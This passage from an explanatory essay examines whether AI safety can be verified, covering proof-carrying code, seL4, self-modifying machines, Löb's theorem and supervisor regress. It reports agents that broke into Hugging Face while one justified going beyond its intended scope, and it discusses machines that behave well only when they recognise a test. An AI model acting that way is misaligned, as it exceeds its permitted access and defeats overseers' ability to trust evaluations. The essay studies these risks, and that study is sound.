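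2. The builder sends the program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The user's computer works out from the program's code exactly which statement the proof has to establish.
4. A small checker goes through the proof line by line. If every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, and the last line is the required statement, the computer runs the program. Otherwise it refuses.

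Finding a proof may be arbitrarily hard, but checking one is a finite, mechanical task. The user doesn't have to trust the builder or even know who it is. If somebody tampers with the program before it reaches the user, either the proof no longer matches the program and the checker rejects it, or the altered program still obeys the policy.

This arrangement is compatible with the theorem because it shifts the burden of proof to the builder. The builder of G would have to supply a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, and the builder of Z, which searches ZFC for a contradiction, could not supply a proof from ZFC if ZFC is consistent. The user would reject both programs. Englert and colleagues recommended the same idea for weapons software, with the manufacturer supplying the proof. It would also work if the builder were a superintelligence, since the checker only has to follow the proof, not find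 it.

### A verified operating-system kernel

The best-known program with a proof of this depth is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system. It shares out memory and processor time among other programs and controls how they communicate. Klein (2009) and his co-authors believed theirs was the first formal proof of functional correctness for a complete, general-purpose kernel. Functional correctness means the code always does what a separate, more abstract specification describes. This implies, for example, that the kernel never crashes or performs an unsafe operation.

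The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the original proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and took about 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, roughly 27 for each line of verified code. Design, documentation, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years, including developing new tools. Donaldson reports that after the team added one feature, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year.

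The proof left out the assembly code and the code that starts the kernel, and it assumed that the hardware works as described. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* argues that listing such assumptions is useful, because anyone who wants to trust the system can examine a few small, specific assumptions instead of many thousands of lines of code. For some types of processor, the proof now extends to the binary code the machine runs. seL4's *Fact Sheet* says the proofs now run to 1.3 million lines and reports no violation of a verified property since 2009. This is the project's own account, and it concerns only the properties proved. Trustworthy Systems warns that users may expect things of the kernel that those properties don't include.

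seL4 also suggests that CSER conceded too much. A kernel exists to run other people's programs, and nobody can decide in general whether those programs stop or what they will compute. The proofs about seL4 hold all the same, because they describe what the kernel does in response to a program's requests, and the kernel responds correctly to any request. So a machine can run arbitrary programs and still have properties that people can prove. On the other hand, these properties are modest. If a program has permission to send messages over a network, it can send harmful ones without making any theorem about the kernel false.

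### Proofs written by AI

At 27 lines of proof per line of code, few people would try to verify anything much larger. Donaldson mentions a study of seL4 and other large verification projects which suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. If that holds in general, a statement ten times as long needs a proof a hundred times as long.

Language models have started to reduce the labour of formal proof. Donaldson, who had largely moved from formal proof to software testing because proofs didn't scale, dates the change to the models of late 2025. With their help he proved a sizeable result in Lean, which he had never used before. He stresses that nobody has to trust the model, because a proof checker with no AI in it verifies its output. He and his collaborators have since begun Keystone, a project to produce formally verified software for running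 language models.

Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, describes using the coding assistant Claude Code to prove one step of a compiler correct. The compiler, CertiCoq, translates programs written in Rocq (the new name for Coq) into C and WebAssembly, and the step gives every intermediate result in a program its own name. Experts had spent several months proving a related step correct, and one of them had begun a proof of this step by hand but set it aside as too complex and time-consuming. Claude Code used the finished proof of the related step as a template. People guided it and reviewed the results but wrote none of the proof, which came to about 7,800 lines and took about 96 hours.

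The theorem covers only programs that finish. The earlier proof also dealt with programs that run forever, but the model found that this part of the technique didn't carry over, and it proved a counterexample. This is a good sign for the method, since the model didn't hide the gap and the checker would have rejected a proof that did. But the task was close to one that people had already solved, and the results elsewhere are less impressive. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that language models failed to prove a representative theorem from seL4, even after researchers gave them the proof assistant's error messages over several rounds.

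If proofs took less work to produce, more programs could be checked in practice. A person would still have to read the statement that the proof establishes and decide whether it is the right one to prove.

### Proven parts and a judge

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025; preprint 2024) outline a design based on this reply in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume that somebody has already written a *judge function*, a program that takes an input and a machine's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Even with such a function, no algorithm can decide for every AI model whether all of its outputs would pass. They conclude that safety should come from the way a machine is built, not from testing an arbitrary finished model.

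Part of Melo and colleagues' plan is to start from a finite stock of components and operations that provably have the desired property, and to build machines only by combining these. This works for halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps, so any finite stack of layers always finishes. Harmlessness is harder to preserve. A device that releases a little gas and a device that makes a spark may each be harmless alone but dangerous together. The plan requires the operations to preserve the desired property, but this leaves open which useful operations would preserve harmlessness.

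Another way to build a checkable system is to use the judge as a filter. The system runs the model and passes its output to the judge. If the judge accepts the output, the system releases it. Otherwise, the system releases a fixed substitute that the judge is known to accept. The proof of safety is short and requires no knowledge of the model, because the system releases only what the judge accepts.

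This construction supports a stronger conclusion than the one Melo and colleagues draw. Suppose a machine's outputs would all pass the judge, but nobody can prove it. If we put that machine inside the system just described, the judge never rejects an output, so the new machine gives the same outputs as the old one, only more slowly, and it can be proved safe. Every machine that is safe by the judge's standard therefore has a provably safe counterpart that does the same things. Although no algorithm can recognise all safe programs, builders who use only programs that can be recognised as safe don't have to give up any safe behaviour.

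The conclusion depends on some demanding conditions. The judge must always finish, the machine must be able to affect the world only through outputs the judge has already seen, and any harm must be visible in a single input and output. An agent that takes a thousand actions might do harm through their combined effect even if each one looks acceptable. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their judge examines only one output of a language model at a time. They also say the main practical difficulty is writing the judge.

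They also require the machine to always halt, since the judge can't examine an output that never arrives. This isn't necessary if the only aim is to prevent bad outputs, because a machine that runs forever without releasing an output can't release a bad one. Halting matters where a lack of output is itself dangerous, as it would be in an autopilot. Their simplest way to guarantee halting is a counter that stops the machine after a set number of steps. Software for language models already cuts off replies this way, but an agent calls the model repeatedly, so the outer loop needs a counter too.

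They also suggest giving the machine a goal in which the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds any possible reward. A counter works whatever the machine's goal is, but this method guarantees halting only if the machine pursues the goal it was given, which is what they wanted to verify.

### A machine that always halts and still defeats every general test

Melo and colleagues claim that if we can be sure a system halts, its other non-trivial properties, "especially their alignment", become decidable as well. As a general claim this is false, and the switch software of Englert and colleagues is already a counterexample. With HarmHumans() in place of the train, it becomes the following clocked machine, C, which we can build for any Turing machine T and input I:

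1. Read the input and let n be its length.
2. Simulate T on I for n steps.
3. If T has stopped by then, run HarmHumans(). If not, do nothing.
4. Stop.

C halts on every input, because it simulates only n steps and HarmHumans() finishes in finite time. But C is harmless on every input exactly when T never halts on I, so no algorithm can decide whether machines like C are harmless on every input.

Logicians have studied this situation without reference to AI. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, considers the functions computed by programs that fix each loop's number of repetitions before the loop begins. Such programs always halt, but no algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it ever outputs 0. This is C's problem with 0 in place of harm. Rice's theorem is false for this class, so the result needs a direct proof like the one above.

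Rice's theorem fails for programs that are guaranteed to halt because some questions about them are decidable. Whether a program outputs 5 on input 0 is undecidable in general, but if the program is certain to halt, we can run it and look. The same goes for any property that depends on a fixed, finite list of inputs. Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, works out exactly which properties are decidable for classes of programs that always halt, including the class of functions computable in polynomial time. Some of these properties concern all inputs. They limit how complex the list of a function's outputs may become as it gets longer, and they are decidable because the program puts an upper bound on that complexity, which leaves only finitely many cases to check. Harmlessness on every input is not decidable for such a class, as C shows.

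Halting therefore helps with Harm(R, D), which concerns one program and one input. If R always halts, an examiner can safely simulate R on D and wait for the simulation to finish. But to approve a machine before its release, she needs an answer for every input, and there are infinitely many.

A fixed limit on running time makes checking possible. Suppose every machine in some class stops within N steps, where N is the same for all inputs. A Turing machine moves at most one square per step, so it can read at most N symbols of its input, and the examiner has only finitely many cases to try. A fixed limit on input length has the same effect if the machine always halts. So does a fixed amount of memory, since the machine must eventually stop or repeat itself. None of these limits applies to C, because its running time grows with its input.

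The specific designs that Melo and colleagues describe mostly have a fixed limit. Their neural network takes inputs of a fixed length of L bits, so there are 2^L possible inputs, which they admit is too many to check one by one. A counter with the same limit for every input would also work. But the limit has to apply to the machine's whole operating life. An agent that stops after every million steps, saves its notes and restarts from them could simulate T a little further in each session and do harm when T finally halts.

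C is no threat to a builder who uses a sound verifier. The verifier rejects C unless somebody proves that T never stops, and a builder who wants a useful machine has no reason to put T in it.

### Proposals for AI with guarantees

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that proving systems safe is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. As Melo and colleagues summarise the proposal, builders would assemble AI from components with proven safety properties, and the hardware would enforce provable rules. Nobody wrote the contents of a trained network, so Tegmark and Omohundro suggest using AI to extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code accompanied by a proof, though nobody has done this for a large language model.

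David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It combines a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, with a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then has to prove that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The proof may establish only that the probability of a violation is below some bound.

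Undecidability doesn't rule out either proposal, since both allow the verifier to reject a safe machine. A more serious objection is that nobody may be able to write an adequate world model or specification. The pump's specification is a single inequality, but proving that the patient will not be harmed would require a model of how the drug affects her body. For seL4, the world model is little more than a description of a processor. A world model for an epidemic, one of the problems Alfonseca and colleagues had in mind, would have to cover how a virus spreads and mutates and how millions of people react to advice. If the model left out something important, people could be harmed even though the proof was valid.

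Defenders can answer that the guarantees need not cover everything. For example, one could verify, without modelling an epidemic, that a machine never sends a command to a laboratory that makes DNA. Such a guarantee might be well worth having, but it is much weaker than a guarantee that the machine will not harm anyone, because it leaves out every other way of doing harm, including persuading a person to send the command.

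AI already helps write proofs, and people can rely on those proofs because a small checker can find any invalid step. AI could also help write world models and specifications, but no such checker can find a fact about the world that a model leaves out, so people could not rely on this work in the same way.

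## The rejoinder that self-modification and supervision bring the limit back

A safety proof covers one program. The seL4 team had to verify their kernel again after adding a single feature, and a superintelligence that could improve its own code might rewrite itself many times a day. Each new version would be a program nobody had examined. A critic can therefore accept that builders can make a checkable machine but object that the proof covers only its first version.

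### Who checks the checker?

Roman Yampolskiy has long argued that nobody can verify or fully control advanced AI. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) starts from the point that we trust a proof only as far as we trust whoever or whatever checked it. The checker may be flawed, so a second checker has to examine it, a third has to examine the second, and so on until we run out of checkers. Yampolskiy concludes that more checking can bring us closer to certainty but never reach it, and he calls superintelligence "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe".

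The regress is real, but it doesn't depend on computability or on anything particular to AI. It applies equally to Pythagoras' theorem and to Yampolskiy's own argument, which he admits is "probably" correct but not guaranteed to be. It also applies to a noughts-and-crosses program, yet Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, calls such a program "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". If a small program can be safe despite the regress, the regress alone can't show that a large one is unsafe.

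In the 2020 paper, Yampolskiy collects impossibility results from fields including control theory and astronomy. He includes the containment proof of Alfonseca and colleagues, but remarks that it works "only for arbitrary programs". He grants that designers can choose a program with the safety properties they want instead of an arbitrary one, but doubts that they will. He puts the chance that safety-minded researchers would build the first general AI at about 1%, because a top machine-learning conference at the time might draw more than 10,000 people and its safety workshop up to 100. If those researchers were ten times as productive as everyone else, the chance would still be only about 9%. In the other 91% of cases, he expects "an arbitrary AI", drawn from the designs that are easiest to build.

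Conference attendance is weak evidence about who will build what. Yampolskiy also uses "arbitrary" in a different sense from the theorem. He means an AI that nobody chose for its safety, while the theorem requires a single algorithm to handle every possible program. A carelessly designed AI is still one program, and a sound verifier can leave it uncertified. Yampolskiy's concern is that people will run an uncertified machine. That may well be the greater danger, but undecidability doesn't make it more likely.

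His worry about self-improvement is harder to answer. He writes that even if we could build a fixed set of values into a machine, we could not know whether a self-modifying intelligence greater than ours would continue to enforce them. He doesn't prove this, but a recent preprint contains an attempted proof.

### Rice's theorem one level up

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether an algorithm can tell if a machine that is safe now will still be safe after rewriting itself. The preprint dates from June 2026 and has not been through peer review. (It also argues, from a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, that finite hardware offers no escape.)

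Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a function Φ on program numbers. If x is the number of the current program, Φ(x) is the number of the program it turns itself into, and Φ(Φ(x)) is the number of the one after that. Φ must be computable and have a value for every program. As in Rice's theorem, safety is a set of functions, and a program is safe if the function it computes belongs to the set.

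His central theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether rewriting leaves its safety status unchanged, so that the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. He assumes the following:

- Rewriting depends only on what a program computes. If two programs compute the same function, their successors also compute the same function.
- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
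- At least one safe program, q, has an unsafe successor.

The first assumption makes "keeps its safety status" a property of the function a program computes, so Rice's theorem applies as long as some programs have this property and others lack it. The silent program has it, because it is unsafe before and after, and the program q lacks it, so the property is undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita describes the result as Rice's theorem applied "one level up".

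The proof is valid, but it establishes nothing about a machine that somebody has already certified as safe. Given any Turing machine T and input I, we can write a program that first runs T on I and then behaves like q. If T halts, this program computes the same function as q, so it is safe before the rewrite and unsafe after it. If T runs forever, the program is silent, so it is unsafe both before and after. An algorithm that could distinguish these cases would solve the halting problem. But the cases already differ in whether the program is safe before the rewrite, so certifying it as safe would already have distinguished them.

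Gumbau Mezquita nevertheless states as a corollary that no algorithm can take a program certified as safe and decide whether its successor will be safe. This doesn't follow from the theorem, and his own example is a counterexample. He calls a program safe if it finishes on every input, and his rewriting keeps a program's answer on input 0 but makes it run forever on every other input. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so an algorithm can decide the question correctly by always answering "no".

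A different example proves the corollary. Suppose that a program is unsafe only if it outputs the number 1, and that each rewrite adds 1 to whatever the program outputs. A program that outputs nothing counts as safe, as it should if safety means not harming anyone. For any program T and input I, write a program that runs T on I and then outputs 0. This program is safe, since it outputs either 0 or nothing. Its successor runs T on I and then outputs 1, so it is unsafe exactly when T halts on I. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every program known to be safe, whether this kind of rewrite will keep it safe.

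The rejoinder therefore has a sound theorem behind it, at least for some ways of rewriting programs. Gumbau Mezquita's version may not cover the way AI systems change in practice, however. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network, and two networks that give identical answers can contain different numbers. The same further training may then make them behave differently from each other. The result of training thus depends on more than the function the network computes, so his appeal to Rice's theorem fails here, although the question may still be undecidable for other reasons.

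### Accepting only rewrites that come with a proof

Gumbau Mezquita derives what he calls the Safety–Generality Dichotomy from the corollary. An algorithm can certify that a system will stay safe only if the function the system computes has stopped changing, and a system whose function has stopped changing is no longer general.

Both halves of this claim are wrong. A universal machine computes a single fixed function, yet it can run any program. A machine could also learn without changing its code, by writing notes in its memory and consulting them later. Conversely, a system can keep changing and still have a lasting safety certificate. Suppose that version n of a program prints the first n prime numbers and then rewrites itself as version n + 1. The function changes with every rewrite, but a one-line proof by induction shows that no version ever harms anyone.

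The same kind of induction works for a machine whose rewrites nobody can foresee, if it follows a suitable rule. Suppose the machine applies proof-carrying code to itself. It writes out its proposed successor without running it, and switches to the new version only if a checker accepts its proof that the code is safe. As long as the axioms prove only truths about programs, a safe version can only turn into another safe version. The theorem requires a safe program with an unsafe successor, so it doesn't apply here. The drawback, as with any sound verifier, is that the machine must turn down some safe rewrites.

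Gumbau Mezquita concedes part of this. If a machine may choose only from a small, fixed set of rewrites, he writes, the impossibility "simply does not apply", though the machine gives up some capacity to improve itself. He thinks less of requiring proofs, because the machine would have to halt after every change and wait for a verdict. If it didn't wait, there would be a period in which an uncertified version was already acting. But nothing has to halt. The old version has a certificate and can go on working while the checker examines the new one, so the only cost is a delay before each improvement takes effect. (Developers in a race might be tempted to skip the delay, of course.)

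He also considers a scheme closer to current practice, in which developers certify the system with 99.9% confidence and certify it again after each rewrite. If each certificate had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would reach 63% after a thousand rewrites. Checked proofs don't accumulate errors in this way, because every rewrite relies on the same checker and the same axioms. If the checker and axioms are right, they remain right for every rewrite, although hardware faults could still add up.

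Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky on what a proof of impossibility would have to show. In one version, it would have to show that no AI can modify itself many times with a known, stable goal and "bounded low cumulative failure probability". Neither Gumbau Mezquita's theorem nor the repaired corollary comes close to showing this.

### The Gödel machine

The idea of a machine that rewrites itself only on the strength of a proof is more than twenty years old. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a machine that starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment, and a *utility function*, which measures how well it is achieving its goal. It works like this:

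1. While the problem solver deals with the world, the searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove things about them. It can extend a proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as fetching an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so it can't insert an invalid step.
2. The searcher looks for a proof that carrying out a particular rewrite now has higher expected utility than continuing to search.
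3. When it finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the searcher and the utility function.

If the machine kept searching, it would make any better rewrite it found later. A machine that switches has therefore proved that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile, which is why Schmidhuber calls its choice globally optimal. He gives a similar reason why later rewrites shouldn't be destructive. The machine makes its first rewrite only if it can prove that the rewrite is useful, taking into account all the later ones it leads to.

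Schmidhuber also discusses Rice's theorem, and accepts that in some situations the machine will never find a proof and that it must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. But he points out that the theorem is about infinite domains, whereas a machine with a limited lifetime will meet only a limited number of events. Some useful proofs may also be easy to find. For example, if a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the searcher and takes almost no time to carry out, the machine may be able to prove it worthwhile without calculating the exact benefit.

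The Gödel machine shows that a machine can be free to rewrite any part of its own code and still have to pass a strict test for each rewrite. In Schmidhuber's design, though, the test is for usefulness, so a machine with a harmful goal would get better and better at pursuing it. A designer who cared about safety would have to make the proof searcher prove safety as well. The optimality theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, which in general isn't enough, because the axioms about the environment could be consistent and still be false.

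### The Löbian obstacle

To prove that a rewrite of itself is good, given all its consequences, a machine has to rely on its successor's reasoning. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) states the resulting requirement as "any theorem it proves after the modification should actually be true". Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, from the same year, describes an obstacle to meeting this requirement.

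The obstacle comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains that it applies to any logical system at least as powerful as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. For any such system T and any statement X, if T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T proves X. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can establish its own reliability about a statement only when it can already prove that statement.

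Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X is true". Let U be T with the extra axiom "X is false". U can then prove that T does not prove X, since otherwise X would be true. But if T does not prove X, adding "X is false" to T causes no contradiction, so U has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so U is inconsistent. "X is false" therefore contradicts T, so T proves X.

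Suppose a machine A acts only when it can prove from T that the action is safe. It must decide whether to switch on a more capable successor, B, which follows the same rule with the same axioms.

1. A knows that B will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. A can't go through B's actions in advance, because B is supposed to think of things that A can't. A therefore needs a general assurance that, for every action, if T proves the action safe, then it is safe.
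3. Suppose T could prove this assurance for every action. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including releasing a lethal virus.
4. So if T proves only truths, it can't prove the assurance, and A can't approve B on these grounds.

A machine that reasons like this can't approve a successor that is exactly as careful as itself, because A can't conclude that B's actions will be safe merely because B will have proved them safe. Yampolskiy quotes a stronger claim, that Löb's theorem may make it impossible for an AI to prove safety properties about itself or its next generation. This claim is too strong, since A can still prove many things about B's code, such as that it contains no harmful instruction.

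One solution is for A to have stronger axioms than B, which imply that whatever B proves about safety is true. A can then approve B, but B's successor needs weaker axioms still, so the machines lose some deductive power with every generation. They can nevertheless keep the axioms they need for many generations. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes that, for any finite set of its own axioms, ZFC can prove that set consistent. If a finite set is strong enough for the machines' work, some larger finite set proves it consistent, a larger one still proves that set consistent, and so on. A machine that starts a thousand steps up this sequence can approve a thousand generations of successors, and the last will still have the axioms it needs. Consistency is enough here because, if a program does harm, a record of its run up to that point is a proof that it does, so a consistent system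 that can follow the run can't also prove the program harmless. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* reports two constructions in which each agent in an endless series can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power.

Another solution is to limit what the machine may change, for example by letting it rewrite everything except the checker and the part that decides whether to switch versions. Löb's theorem then matters much less, because it limits what the machine can prove about its own reasoning but doesn't stop the builders from trusting that reasoning. Suppose each version may hand over only to a successor that comes with a checked proof from T. The proof must show that the successor does no harm while it runs and follows this same rule when it hands over. Both are facts about a particular piece of code,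 so T doesn't have to prove its own soundness. Anyone who believes that T proves only truths about programs can conclude by induction that no version will ever do harm. The machine may be unable to prove from T that this belief is correct, but people assume it whenever they rely on a proof from T.

Researchers have also looked for kinds of reasoning that avoid the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, become inconsistent once agents can reason about self-referential sentences. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests a more speculative idea, a system that weighs arguments and revises its estimates instead of proving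 theorems. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to such a system, so it might be able to trust itself, but in 2022 nobody understood well enough how it would work to investigate this properly.

### An endless chain of supervisors

Another AI might be able to supervise a self-modifying machine that people can't keep up with. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that would let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise stronger ones. Gumbau Mezquita argues that supervision only moves the problem to the supervisor. He says a supervisor has to be a general AI itself to audit one, so nobody can certify that it will remain reliable, and it needs a supervisor of its own, which leaves the last supervisor uncertified however many are added. Yampolskiy expects a similar regress, because he thinks a controller must be at least as smart as the machine it controls.

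Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about the tower assumes that every supervisor also modifies itself, and in a way that can make a safe program unsafe. He doesn't defend this assumption, and his argument that supervisors must be general doesn't support it, since a general program can run the same code forever. If the supervisor at the top never changes, it stays as reliable as it is today, and the tower can end there.

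A supervisor also doesn't have to be general. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication. Yampolskiy's own list of verifiers includes algorithms that quickly check a solution, however hard it was to find. A proof checker is another example. It goes through a finite list of lines and always finishes, without having to run the program that the proof is about or understand how anyone thought of the proof. Schmidhuber likewise notes that checking a proof takes up very little of his machine's lifetime. A small, fixed program can therefore supervise a superintelligence in every respect in which the superintelligence can prove that it is safe. Someone still has to check the checker, but people can read a small program and compare it with independently written checkers.

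Yampolskiy also argues that anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions would have to be as smart as it is. Supervision doesn't require that kind of prediction. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves, but she can be certain each of his bishops will stay on squares of one color.

The argument about supervisors is stronger when there is no proof to check. Nobody knows how to prove much about what a large language model will do, so its supervisor, whether a person or another model, has to judge it by other means and may be wrong.

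### Passing every test

Gumbau Mezquita's last theorem concerns verifiers that, at each stage, test the current version of a program on a finite set of inputs. He calls such a verifier *faithful* if it certifies every program that behaves correctly on all the inputs it tests. He proves that for any faithful verifier, there is a sequence of unsafe programs that it certifies at every stage.

Suppose the testers try inputs 0 to 100 on the first version, 0 to 101 on the second, and so on. Suppose also that each version behaves correctly on the inputs the testers will try and wrongly on all others. Each version then passes all its tests but fails on the next input.

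Self-modification isn't essential here, because a single program could fool a single round of tests in the same way. The theorem depends on the verifier checking only outputs, not the program or a proof about it. An invariant proved that the loop through the even numbers is harmless, which testing couldn't do. A verifier that requires a proof isn't faithful in Gumbau Mezquita's sense, because it rejects programs that pass every test. He dismisses such verifiers because they reject safe systems, but every sound verifier rejects some safe systems.

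The theorem is a fair warning about testing. Gumbau Mezquita doesn't claim that such a sequence is likely to arise by accident, but a machine that could recognize a test might behave well during it on purpose. His construction requires the test inputs to be known in advance, so testers can guard against it by choosing inputs at random and keeping them secret. If a machine can't tell when it is being tested and misbehaves on 1% of inputs, 500 random tests will miss the problem less than 1% of the time, but they will almost certainly miss it if the machine misbehaves on only one input in a billion.

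## Whether real machines fall under the theorem

The theorems about halting and harm assume that the machine being examined has unlimited memory, which no real machine has. Alfonseca and colleagues also assumed that a superintelligence could run any program (their Assumption 2). Critics reject both assumptions, arguing that every question about a machine with finite memory is decidable and that a capable machine doesn't need to run arbitrary programs.

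### Agents that run code

Nobody has refuted CSER's claim that an AI could be very capable without being able to run arbitrary programs, but developers have built AIs that can run them because running code is so useful. A coding agent such as Claude Code is a language model in a loop. The model writes a program, ordinary software runs it, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. Since a language such as Python can express any algorithm, an agent with a Python interpreter is a universal machine, apart from limits on memory and time.

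Such an agent can also meet the condition that Assumption 2 left out, that the machine carries out a program described in its input even if the program is harmful. People often give agents instructions like "run the tests, and when they finish, publish the new version". Someone could instead write, "Run this script, and when it finishes, delete the customer database." An agent that obeys every such instruction deletes the database exactly when the script stops. If memory and time were unlimited, no algorithm could predict for every script whether this would happen. But the prediction is easy if the agent refuses to delete the database whatever the script does, so the argument depends on the agent's obedience rather than its intelligence.

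Developers usually run an agent's code in a *sandbox*, an environment that lets the agent run any program but restricts which files and network addresses the program can reach. They may also set a time limit, which makes the outcome decidable provided that the limit covers everything the agent does and not just one session.

The restrictions also have to hold. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and classed it as a "misalignment incident". It quotes an agent that described the attack as "outside intended scope" but favoured continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. An agent that gets into other computers can use their memory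 and processing time, so the limits of the original machine no longer apply to it.

### Transformers with and without limits

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, networks in which each position in a text can draw information from other positions. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, cites several proofs that transformers are *Turing-complete*, meaning they can simulate any Turing machine. In these proofs, the model runs repeatedly, adding each output to the text it reads, so the text serves as the Turing machine's tape. The text must be able to grow without limit, and in some proofs the numbers inside the network also become more precise as it grows. A real model has a maximum text length, called its *context window*, and stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Agarwal therefore accepts that today's language models are not Turing-complete in the sense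 that Rice's theorem requires.

A transformer with fixed precision that reads the text only once can be weak even at simple tasks. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a simplified kind that has access to the order of the letters in a text but not their numbered positions. No transformer of this kind can determine, for texts of every length, whether a row of a's contains an even number of them, although a machine with two states and no tape can. This weakness matters less for an agent, which can write a short program to count the letters.

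### What finite memory settles

A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states. If nothing outside affects it, each state determines the next. Within 2^M steps, it must therefore stop or return to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat the same steps forever. An examiner can find out whether it will ever do harm by simulating it for 2^M steps.

If the machine receives input, the examiner has to follow every possible input from every state she reaches, but there are still only finitely many combinations of state and input. If no sequence of inputs leads to a harmful command, the machine will never give one. If some sequence does, the machine's safety depends on whether it ever receives that sequence, which she can't determine by examining the machine alone.

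So finite memory makes questions about a closed machine decidable. If a machine has M bits of memory and takes no input, a computer with a little over twice that memory can check it, using M bits to copy the machine's memory and about M more to count its steps. Melo and colleagues object that checking any finite computer would take a much bigger one, which would itself need checking by a still bigger one, but this is wrong as far as memory is concerned.

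The main obstacle is time. A machine with a million bits of memory, which is very little by modern standards, has so many possible states that the number is 301,030 digits long. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the number has about 40 billion digits. Melo and colleagues accept that decidability is useless on this scale and want designers to keep the number of cases closer to 2^80.

A language model's possible inputs are just as numerous. The model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, or about 10^4,699. A computer that had tested a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^36 of them.

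These numbers make it impossible to try every case, but a proof may still be possible. CSER's program prints "I am not dangerous" whatever the prompt, and we can tell this from its code without running any tests. The remaining question is whether every machine can be checked this way.

### From undecidable to intractable

Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input. It usually counts a problem as tractable if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, which means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2^n, soon becomes unmanageable. Four terms describe the harder problems in this debate:

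- *NP* is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give us one for every problem in NP. It is *NP-complete* if it is also in NP itself.
- *coNP* is the same class with "no" in place of "yes", and the *coNP-complete* problems are the hardest ones in it.
- *PSPACE* is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
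- *EXPSPACE* is the corresponding class for an exponential amount of memory.

The question of whether a machine is safe on every input is in coNP if the machine always finishes quickly, because a single harmful input proves that it is unsafe. Deciding whether a machine with M bits of memory can ever reach a harmful state is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. Nobody has proved this for all NP-hard problems, but there is a proof for EXPSPACE-complete problems.

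These results rule out a fast algorithm that handles every case, just as undecidability rules out any algorithm that does. They also describe how the work grows with the size of the input, whereas a single case has a fixed size. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has about 10^44 positions, far too many to search. But a hardness result for chess on N by N boards doesn't determine how hard the ordinary game is, since N is always 8. Similarly, a hardness result for machines in general doesn't determine how hard it is to check a particular machine.

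### Checking neural networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves a result of this kind for a common type of neural network. Each node adds up weighted values from the previous layer and then applies a function called *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The paper proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given range leads to an output in a forbidden range.

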